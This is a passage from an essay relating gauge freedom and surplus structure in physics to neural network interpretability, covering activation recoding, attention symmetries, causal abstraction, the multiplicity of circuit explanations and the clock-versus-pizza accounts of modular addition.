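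Whether two networks are empirically equivalent depends on what counts as their empirical content. If only the output for each input in the range counts, any two networks with identical outputs are equivalent, and questions about their internal quantities are as empty as the positivists thought questions about unobservable things were. But networks with the same ordinary outputs can respond differently to interventions. If outputs after interventions also count, those networks are not empirically equivalent.

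Sklar's objection applies even then. In a suitable electric circuit, charge and current obey the same equations as the oscillator's position and velocity. A network trained only on the numbers could have the same weights, activations and responses to intervention whether the numbers came from the spring or the circuit. Researchers have to know that they came from the spring to say that one of the network's quantities represents position.

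## Redundant description in physics and in neural networks

The two versions of Newtonian gravitation are equivalent only if adding a uniform field changes nothing real. Electromagnetism allows many more changes of this kind, and hardly any physicist thinks they alter the world. Some researchers now apply the same idea, called gauge freedom, to neural networks, because we can change a network's activations and weights together without changing any output. A mismatch between a network's quantities and those humans use might then be only a difference in coordinates.

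### Many potentials for one field

The terminals of a car battery differ by 12 volts. We can label them 0 and 12, or 100 and 112, without changing any current in the car, because the electric field depends only on how the potential changes from place to place. When charges are at rest, the field is *E* = −∇*φ*, where *φ* is the electric potential and ∇*φ*, its gradient, gives the direction and steepness of its increase. Adding a constant to *φ* does not change ∇*φ*.

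To include magnetism, physicists add a second potential, *A*, which has a direction as well as a size at every point. The fields are then *E* = −∇*φ* − ∂*A*/∂*t* and *B* = ∇ × *A*, where ∇ × *A*, the curl, measures how strongly *A* circulates around a point. We can now take any smooth function *χ* of position and time and make two replacements:

- *A* becomes *A* + ∇*χ*.
- *φ* becomes *φ* − ∂*χ*/∂*t*.

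The magnetic field stays the same because a gradient has zero curl. The electric field stays the same because the new terms, +∇(∂*χ*/∂*t*) from *φ* and −∂(∇*χ*)/∂*t* from *A*, cancel. Physicists call this change to the potentials a gauge transformation. It allows much more freedom than relabelling a battery, because *χ* can vary from place to place in any way we like.

The potentials *A* = (0, 2*x*, 0) and *A* = (−2*y*, 0, 0) both describe a uniform magnetic field of strength 2 that points straight up. They differ by the gradient of −2*xy*. At the point *x* = 1, *y* = 0, the first potential has strength 2 and the second is zero, so the strength of the potential there depends on which one we choose.

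A gauge-invariant quantity keeps its value under every such transformation. The fields are gauge-invariant, and so is the total of *A* around a closed loop, which equals the magnetic flux through the loop. Around a square with sides of length 1 and a corner at the origin, the total is 2 for both potentials, although one contributes only along the right-hand side and the other only along the top.

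Physicists fix the gauge by imposing a condition that selects one description from each set of equivalent descriptions. Electricians do this when they call the ground 0 volts. A common condition is that *A* has no sources or sinks. Both potentials in the example satisfy it, so fixing the gauge completely can take more than one condition.

### Is the redundancy surplus?

*Symmetry as a Guide to Superfluous Theoretical Structure* counts a theory as having superfluous structure if it offers several representations of one physical situation, so the potentials would count as superfluous. Weatherall (2015), in *Understanding “Gauge”*, points out that "gauge theory" sometimes means a theory with more structure than it needs. But physicists also use the term for a family of theories modelled on electromagnetism, whose basic quantity is a connection, a rule for comparing things at neighbouring points.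 General relativity and geometrized Newtonian gravitation both belong to this family. Weatherall argues that a theory can belong to it without having surplus structure.

Weatherall tests for surplus by asking whether the translation from potentials to fields is full. As with gravitation, it is full only if we count gauge transformations as arrows, so the surplus comes from treating different potentials as different situations, which the equations do not require.

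*Sophistication about Symmetries* (Dewar, 2017) compares two ways to rewrite the theory if the differences between such potentials are unreal. Reduction replaces the quantities that change under the symmetry with invariant ones, so that equivalent models become a single model. Sophistication keeps the old quantities but treats models related by the symmetry as having the same structure.

Dewar illustrates both with a world that contains only gloves. In the original theory, every glove is left-handed or right-handed and none is both. Exchanging "left" and "right" throughout turns any model of the theory into another model. The reduced theory drops both words and keeps only the relation "has the same handedness as". It needs axioms for this relation, such as that if glove *a* matches *b*, then *b* matches *a*. This follows from the definition of "same handedness" in the original theory, but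 is an unexplained law in the reduced one. In the sophisticated theory, there are still two kinds of glove, but there is no fact about which kind in one possible world corresponds to which kind in another.

Electric fields give a less artificial example of this drawback. When charges are at rest, the electric field never circulates. The theory with potentials explains this because the field is a gradient, whereas a theory with only fields needs it as an assumption. Dewar admits that people may disagree about how much such explanations are worth.

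It can also be hard to find a reduced theory at all. In an experiment that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm described in 1959, electrons pass on either side of a long, shielded coil. The magnetic field is zero everywhere the electrons go, yet changing the current in the coil shifts the pattern they form on a screen. The fields along the electrons' paths don't account for this shift, but the total of *A* around the coil does, and it is gauge-invariant. Dewar notes that the full set of such loop quantities contains everything invariant in the theory, but in 2017 nobody knew whether a manageable set of equations could govern them.

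Sophistication can seem too easy because it appears to remove structure just by declaring that it does not count. Dewar replies that this follows how mathematicians use the word "structure", who say that two objects have the same structure if they are isomorphic. Dewar also proves that the reduced and sophisticated glove theories are categorically equivalent to each other, and that neither is equivalent to the original. This is a good answer to the charge that sophistication merely hides surplus structure, because in this case it removes as much as reduction does.

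Physicists often say that a redundancy is essential to a theory. In *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017) explain this by arguing that we need the redundancy to join local descriptions together. Their main example is a magnetic monopole, an isolated magnetic pole, which nobody has observed. No single smooth potential can cover a sphere around the monopole, so physicists use one potential everywhere except the sphere's south pole and another everywhere except its north pole.

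Suppose the monopole has charge 3, in suitable units, and the sphere has radius 1. Along the equator, the northern potential points east and the southern one points west, both with strength 1.5. They differ by a gauge transformation that winds around a circle three times for each trip around the equator, and the number of turns equals the charge. If we required the two potentials to agree exactly where they overlap, we could describe only a charge of zero. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a theory needs the gauge transformations as well as the potentials to build global situations from local ones. They also mention vortices in condensed matter, so the argument does not depend on monopoles existing.

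Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, accept this conclusion but object to the word "surplus". Suppose we use arrows in a plane to represent compass directions. If the plane has no lengths or angles, any arrow can stand for north, and any arrow not parallel to it can stand for east. If the plane does have angles, the arrow for east must be at right angles to the arrow for north. Adding structure leaves us fewer choices, so a theory with many equivalent ways to represent something may have less structure than a theory with few.

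Bradley and Weatherall contrast this with a model that uses coloured billiard balls to represent colourless gas particles. The difference between red and blue balls is surplus in the usual, unwelcome sense, because nothing in the gas corresponds to it. Nguyen and colleagues defend the other kind of redundancy, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

### Symmetry is not enough

All of this assumes that we know which transformations leave the world unchanged. *Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot, 2011) describes a disagreement about whether they are the symmetries of the theory. Optimists think that some definition of symmetry makes this true, and pessimists think that none does. Belot challenges a common definition, on which a symmetry is any transformation that turns solutions of the equations into solutions. We can define such a transformation to swap any two solutions, so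 if symmetry in this sense implied physical equivalence, all solutions would be equivalent.

The oscillator shows how implausible that is. Doubling the position and velocity at every moment turns each of its motions into another possible motion. The state (3, 4) becomes (6, 8), and the weight swings visibly farther, 10 units from its rest point instead of 5.

Fletcher (2021), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, replies that a good argument against surplus structure never relied on that definition. It uses only transformations that preserve both the laws and everything observable. If such a transformation changes a quantity, we should, other things being equal, prefer an interpretation on which that quantity is not real. This excludes the doubled oscillator. Luc also defends treating symmetry-related models as one possible world, and argues that philosophers' counterexamples from scientific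 practice do not satisfy all the assumptions they need.

Shamik Dasgupta thinks definitions like Fletcher's are circular, because physicists often use symmetries to work out what is observable. Fletcher answers that physicists revise their views about symmetries and about what is observable together, as experiments and arguments come in, until the two fit. This seems a fair description of physics, but it means that we cannot tell from the mathematics alone which differences are redundant.

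### Recoding a layer

In a neural network, a layer's activations for some input form a list *h*. If the next step is linear, it multiplies *h* by a matrix of weights *W* to produce the output *Wh*. Let *D* be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix *D*⁻¹ undoes it. If we replace *h* with *Dh* and *W* with *WD*⁻¹, the output becomes *WD*⁻¹*Dh*, which equals *Wh* because *D*⁻¹ undoes *D*.

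For example, let two inputs have activations *h* = (1, 0) and *g* = (0, 1), and let the weights be *W* = (2, 3). Let *D* have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so it adds the second activation to the first. Its inverse subtracts the second from the first, and *WD*⁻¹ = (2, 1).

| | Original | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the first input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activations for the second input | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
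| Weights | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Outputs | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Cosine between the two activation lists | 0 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |

The cosine measures the angle between two lists of activations. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers often treat a high cosine as a sign that a network represents two things as similar. In the table, the same two inputs go from unrelated to fairly similar by this measure, while the outputs stay the same.

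Calculating a cosine involves multiplying lists of activations together, and recoding can change the result. The product of *h* and *g* is *h*ᵀ*g* before recoding and *h*ᵀ*D*ᵀ*Dg* afterwards, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The two products are equal for every *h* and *g* only if *D*ᵀ*D* leaves every list unchanged, as it does when *D* is a rotation. In Bradley and Weatherall's terms, linear readout requires only a plane without angles, but a cosine also requires angles.

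Other quantities stay the same under recoding. These include the number of independent directions that the activations occupy and the output of a linear probe, provided we recode the probe's weights in the same way as *W*. In the oscillator example, a matrix *D* with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) converts the activations of the network that stores position and velocity into those of the network that stores their sum and difference. Raising one stored number by 2 had different effects in the two networks because the interventions were not equivalent. Adding 2 to the position corresponds to adding 2 to both the sum and the difference. If we translate the intervention along with the activations, the networks respond in the same way.

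Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in trained networks. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, applied an invertible matrix to its hidden activations and put the inverse into the final classifier. The outputs changed by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error, and every prediction stayed the same. The cosines between images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. Roughly eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine stayed the same, with an average overlap of 0.72, counting shared neighbours as a fraction of all those on either list.

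In a network trained on small colour photographs, the cosine changed less, by 0.05, and the overlap was almost the same. When Cain used a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37 percent of the photographs. The algebra guarantees that the outputs stay the same, so these results measure only the distortion caused by the matrices Cain chose. They do not show that separately trained networks differ in this way.

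Some models have this freedom without any inserted matrix. Cain cites work by Steck and colleagues on matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict a person's rating of a film by multiplying a list of numbers for the person by a list for the film. Doubling the first number in every person's list and halving the first number in every film's list leaves all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between the films' lists.

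Cain proposes using quantities that recoding cannot change, or else fixing the gauge. Whitening is one way to fix it, by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If two networks differ only by an invertible matrix, whitening reduces the difference to a rotation, which doesn't change cosines. But whitening depends on which inputs we record, and it gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. In the digit network, the variance along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening enlarged the weakest direction about 49 times relative to the strongest. If the weakest direction was mostly noise, that noise affects the whitened cosines as much as the signal does.

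### What the architecture leaves free

Cain's matrix works because the step after it is linear. Most layers also apply a fixed function to each unit separately, and applying *D* before that function usually gives a different result from applying it after. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we apply ReLU to (1, −1) first, we get (1, 0), which *D* leaves unchanged. If we apply *D* first, we get (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Because the results differ, we cannot absorb *D* into the weights on either side.

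Two kinds of change to a ReLU layer do leave the network's output the same. We can reorder the units, and we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number if we divide its outgoing weights by the same number. GELU, a smooth function that many language models use, allows the reordering but not the rescaling. So the architecture singles out a set of axes, one for each unit, which interpretability researchers call a privileged basis. These axes need not be meaningful to people, though. Many of the units that respond to both cats' heads and the fronts of cars lie on such axes.

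This limits what we can conclude from Cain's experiments. The recoded digit network computes the same function as the original, but it has an extra linear step. If the hidden layer uses ReLU, the original activations can never be negative, whereas the recoded ones can. Whether the recoded network is another version of the original or a different network depends on which architectures we allow. Cain acknowledges that larger transformers may contain more structure that restricts the choice of gauge.

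Normalization is one such restriction. A transformer's layers read from and add to a running list of activations called the residual stream. In many models, each layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides the list by its size. Rotation preserves size. For example, rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves its length at 5. If we fold RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the weights that follow, we can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every layer to match without changing the outputs. We cannot do the same with an uneven stretch, because RMSNorm would then divide by the wrong amount. Since rotations preserve cosines, the cosine between two directions in such a residual stream is gauge-invariant, even though the individual axes are not.

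An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, can also be described in many equivalent ways. The head computes a list of numbers called a query for one word and another called a key for a second word. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the total determines how much information passes. We can apply any invertible matrix to the keys without changing the total if we apply a compensating matrix to the queries. We can also recode the information that the head moves, called the value, if the weights that receive it undo the change.

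Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that in standard attention, apart from degenerate cases, these recodings and reorderings of the heads are the only ways to change the weights without changing the outputs. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. A model of that size typically has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 numbers in each key and value, which gives 12 × 12 × (64² + 64²) = 1,179,648. In tests on versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, these recodings preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other recodings caused large errors.

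Models such as LLaMA and Qwen can be recoded in fewer ways than GPT-2. They encode a word's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key by angles that depend on that position. A recoding must give the same result whether we apply it before or after these rotations, which typically leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair. For keys of 64 numbers, this reduces the free dimensions from 4,096 to 64. The way a key divides into pairs therefore has a fixed meaning in LLaMA, whereas the angle between two keys in GPT-2 does not.

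### How the choice of gauge changes what a parameter means

Where some freedom remains, we have to fix the gauge before we can interpret any individual parameter. Geneticists face this problem with sequence-function models, which predict a measurable activity, such as how strongly a protein binds, from a sequence of DNA or amino acids. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a minimal example with sequences of a single letter, A or B. The activity of A is 0 and the activity of B is 2. The model has a constant plus one parameter for each letter, so it uses three parameters to describe two activities. If the constant is *z*, the parameter for A is −*z* and the parameter for B is 2 − *z*, the predictions are the same for any value of *z*.

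| Constant | A | B | What the constant means | What the letter parameters mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | The activity of A | The effect of changing A to each letter |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | The average activity | Each letter's difference from the average |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | The activity of B | The effect of changing B to each letter |

The parameter for A is 0, −1 or −2, and none of these is the true effect of A. The difference between the two letter parameters is 2 in every row. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a model of how the bacterial protein CRP binds to DNA. The parameter for each DNA letter changes with the gauge, but the differences between the parameters at the same position do not.

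Even those differences can change once a model includes interactions. Posfai and colleagues fitted such a model to measurements of nearly 160,000 variants of GB1, a small protein domain that binds to antibodies, which differed at four positions. The model had one constant, 80 parameters for single amino acids and 2,400 for pairs. Its score for the natural protein was 4.47 higher than for the average variant on a logarithmic scale, a more than twentyfold difference in binding.

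How much of that advantage comes from single amino acids and how much from pairs depends on the baseline. If we measure effects relative to the average variant, single amino acids contribute 2.32 and pairs contribute 2.15. If we measure them relative to the natural protein, the constant is that protein's own score and both contributions are zero. So we can't conclude from a large interaction term in a model alone that the amino acids interact strongly in the natural protein.

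Posfai and colleagues used this freedom to choose a gauge for each group of variants they wanted to understand. In one group, position 41 holds leucine or phenylalanine and position 54 holds glycine. Replacing the amino acid at position 41 lowers the score by 3.39 on average, and replacing the one at position 54 lowers it by 3.75. The average pair parameter for replacing both is +2.85, because the first change has already destroyed most of the binding and the second can do little further harm. These numbers are objective facts about a stated group of variants, and they mislead only if someone reads them as facts about GB1 in general.

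Removing the 238 redundant parameters from the GB1 model's 2,481 would mean treating some amino acids as a baseline or combining several in one parameter. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2024), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, prove that, trivial cases aside, a model must have gauge freedoms if it treats all letters at a position alike and each parameter measures the effect of particular letters. They compare this with electromagnetism, where the potentials are redundant but simplify the equations and make it clear that the laws are the same for observers moving at different speeds. Both cases favour Dewar's sophistication over reduction.

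The scores that a language model computes have a similar freedom. The model gives every possible next word a score, raises *e* to the power of that score and divides by the total over all words to get a probability. Adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. Saying that an attention head adds 3 to the score for "Paris" is therefore meaningless unless we also say what it adds to the scores for other words. The head's effect on the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" is gauge-invariant.

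### Axes that training prefers

Training can favour some axes even where the architecture does not. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight, which is along the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases. Adam's training path therefore depends on the axes, even in a residual stream that we could rotate freely after training.

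Rotating a network's activations doesn't change how plain gradient descent affects its outputs, but other recodings can. In the earlier example, the original and recoded networks both give outputs 2 and 3. Suppose a training step is meant to raise the output on the second input. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the activations on that input. In the original network the activations are (0, 1), so a step of size 1 changes the weights from (2, 3) to (2, 4), and the outputs become 2 and 4. In the recoded network the activations are (1, 1), so the same step changes the weights from (2, 1) to (3, 2), and the outputs become 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4.

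If we only want to know what function the finished network computes, I think a basis that training picks out is still a mere convention wherever a recoding preserves that function. If we also want to know how the network will respond to further training, the basis and the angles matter. The cosine of 0.71 reflected something real, namely that learning about one input would affect the other. This fits Fletcher's account, in which new observations can show that a supposed symmetry is not a symmetry.

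Even so, a basis can be real without revealing anything about the subject the network has learned. Posfai and colleagues show that L2 regularization, a common penalty on the squares of a model's parameters, always selects one particular gauge. In the example with the letters A and B, a very weak L2 penalty gives a constant of about 0.67 and letter parameters of about −0.67 and 1.33. The constant is neither the average activity nor the activity of either letter. Posfai and colleagues also show that we can design a different penalty that gives the same predictions in another gauge. The individual values therefore reflect the choice of penalty as well as the biology.

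The same could be true of a neural network whose axes do not match scientific categories. One test is to retrain the architecture with a different optimizer or penalty. If the new network gives the same outputs but its axes have moved, the subject did not require the original axes.

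## When two networks, or two accounts of one network, share a mechanism

Two neural networks with the same outputs may carry out the same computation in different coordinates, as a network does before and after linear recoding, or they may carry out different computations. Three pupils multiplying 25 × 16 can differ in the same ways. The first uses long multiplication, adding 150 and 250. The second doubles one number while halving the other, going from 25 × 16 to 50 × 8 and then to 100 × 4. The third does the first pupil's long multiplication in Roman numerals. All three get 400, but only the first and third do the same calculation.

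We can tell these cases apart by changing a number in the working. Adding 10 to the first pupil's 150 makes the answer 410, and the same change in Roman numerals gives CDX, which is also 410. Adding 10 to the second pupil's 50 makes the answer 480.

### Matching interventions

The theory of causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. In this theory, an account of a network is a simpler algorithm with its own variables. A researcher pairs each variable with some part of the network, and each change to a variable with an intervention on that part. We can then intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the account's variables, or make the paired change in the account and run that. The account is an exact abstraction of the network if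 the two results always agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees, who must decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A pair of identical stars matches a pair of identical squares. Two pairs also match if the objects within each pair differ.

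In a simplified version of their example, each object is a 0 or a 1, and four hidden units compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃). The first two units add up to 0 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are identical and 1 if they differ, and the other two do the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The output is the absolute difference between these sums, which is 0 if the relations match (both pairs are identical or both differ) and 1 otherwise.

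Suppose one researcher thinks the first two units store whether the first pair is identical, and another thinks they store the first object. Both accounts give the right answer for all sixteen inputs. To decide between them, we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 0), where the objects in each pair differ and the output is normally 0. During this run, we replace the activations of the first two units with their values from a run on (1, 1, 0, 0), which are both 0. The output becomes 1.

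The first account predicts this change, because "identical" has replaced "different" for the first pair only. Because the first object is 1 in both runs, the second account incorrectly predicts no change. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. An account's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which its prediction matches the network's output.

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable in an account. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task, they could not match the account's variables to such groups, but they succeeded after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* therefore defines implementation so that we can first apply a reversible change of variables and then group the new variables. Whether a network implements an algorithm then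 depends on which changes of variables we permit.

A network might store whether the first pair is identical and what the final answer is, but never whether the second pair is identical. We can work out the missing judgement from the two stored values, so a reversible translation exists. But to change the first judgement while leaving the second alone, we have to set one stored value and rewrite the rule that produces the other. Many people would hesitate to say that this network judges each pair and then compares the judgements.

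*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper, points out that even perfect agreement under matched interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables also requires each one to have a separate part of the network.

### How many accounts fit one network?

Two rival accounts can both pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival accounts in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. We can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, and they tested two. One combines "*A* or *B*" with "not both", and the other combines "only *A*" with "only *B*".

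| *A*, *B* | *A* or *B* | Not both | Only *A* | Only *B* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are different computations. The first method's intermediate values are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second method's are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). We therefore cannot recover either method's intermediate values from the other's.

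Méloux and colleagues started from the network, deleted parts of it and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the units in each circuit with logic gates consistent with the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 in all. They also searched in the other direction, starting from the two methods and looking for groups of units on which every swap had the effect that the method predicted. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each method. So many explanations fit partly because a unit with a different activation for each input can be labelled as several different gates, depending on which activations we read as 0 and which as 1.

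The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit, and a single method in two places counts as two accounts. But both methods passed in the same network, which is a real conflict.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of accounts. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also finds more equivalent circuits in wider networks and on simpler tasks. Methods that make networks sparser were only weakly related to uniqueness.

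Real models are far larger and perform much harder tasks, which could raise or lower the number of accounts. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why. The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, which can return different features when trained on the same network.

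Méloux and colleagues say that whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Any account that lets us predict or control a network is good enough for those purposes, but understanding the network may require stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest account is not enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more node. They suggest requiring an account to cover all of a network's states and to show that anything it leaves out has no effect.

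They also compare the situation to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which they describe as positing different entities while making identical predictions. The two XOR methods conflict more clearly than the two theories do, because the theories are equivalent on some readings.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

If many accounts fit each network, we learn little by comparing one account of each. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare whole sets instead. In their terms, an interpretation is a simplified algorithm that describes a network, and an implementation is any network that the algorithm describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of each is close to some implementation of the other.

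The attraction of this definition is that we can estimate equivalence without writing down either interpretation. Sun and Toneva's procedure, Congruity, has four steps:

1. In each of two networks, find the components that have no effect on how it does the task.
2. Change or remove some of these components to make variants, which should keep the original interpretation.
3. Measure how accurately a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another, in both directions.
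4. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, and repeat with new variants.

The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant. It is 1 if that happens only half the time, because the other network is then as close as a variant would be. A network that was closer to its own variant in 150 of 200 comparisons would score 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose methods they knew. Each transformer decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same method had high scores. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting method and one counting method averaged 0.01. Congruity therefore also gives some idea of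 how different two methods are.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models on indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 small and medium, and another in Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva are not sure why two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected.

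This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in their training and architecture, which could lower the scores between them even if their algorithms were the same. Sun and Toneva also used circuits that others had already found to make the variants, so the procedure still relied partly on interpretation.

The most ambitious test compared predicting the next word or punctuation mark with naming a word's part of speech, both within GPT-2. The average score was 0.48. It was higher when the next item was a closing bracket or a mark that ends a sentence, such as a full stop, all of which depend heavily on grammar. It was no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

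Sun and Toneva also prove that similar representations limit how much two interpretations can differ, and that similar interpretations limit how much two representations can differ. The first guarantee is weak if an interpretation covers very different networks. Both guarantees depend on using linear maps to compare activations, and linear maps cannot convert the oscillator's amplitude and phase into position and velocity.

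### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have argued over the same issue in networks that do modular addition, where sums wrap around so that 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and reported two different procedures. Both begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), this arrangement recurs across studies of the task.

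The clock procedure adds angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1.

The pizza procedure instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is on the line through the centre that runs from 15 degrees to 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, once we ignore full turns, so the answer is again 1. Every other pair of numbers that add up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line. The regions around such lines look like slices of pizza.

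The midpoint moves towards the centre as the numbers get farther apart around the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is 0.97 from the centre, and the midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from it. The midpoint of 3 and 9 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the pizza procedure gives the same result for 3 + 9 and 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Pizza networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

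We can write both procedures as formulas for the score of each candidate answer *c*:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is 2π*k*/59, and the whole number *k* sets the order of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention they had set to always give both numbers equal weight. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the transformer's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. The transformer's accuracy also fell to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart. In a transformer with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the distance.

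Their explanation is that the clock procedure has to multiply inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. As they increased the strength of attention, networks switched from the pizza procedure to the clock. Some networks may have mixed the two, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all.

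A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues for a common description. It compares both kinds of network to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4 is 10. Because 59 is prime, it cannot be split into smaller factors as 12 can be split into 3 and 4, but groups of units do something similar. In one pizza network, a unit that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Several groups with different spacings together narrow down the answer.

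Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock procedure does not arise naturally in training. They re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. They analysed the pre-ReLU values of all first-layer units with the same *k* together, rather than one unit at a time. In both networks these values formed the disc of midpoints, and two directions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

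A third design, which received the two numbers side by side, stored each number's position on the circle separately, so its activations formed a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the two positions turns the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that networks universally learn either the torus or a linear projection of it.

That projection loses which number came first, so it can't be reversed. Order doesn't matter for addition, and with 59 numbers the disc still contains everything else about the pair. Subtraction depends on order, so it could be computed from the torus but not from the disc. The torus and the disc are therefore alternative descriptions only for a task in which order makes no difference.

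The evidence that the first layers agree is strong, but it is weaker for the networks as a whole, because later layers could use the same disc in different ways. Any common description also has to explain why the two networks responded differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle.

### Irreducible representations and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, called S₅. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order usually matters. Researchers have given two explanations of similar networks trained on such groups.

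In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) gave an account based on irreducible representations. A representation, in this mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to every operation, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. It is irreducible if we cannot split it into smaller ones. On this account, a network turns its two inputs into matrices and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest for the right answer.

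For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock score. Chughtai and colleagues were therefore claiming that the clock algorithm generalises to all groups, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put it.

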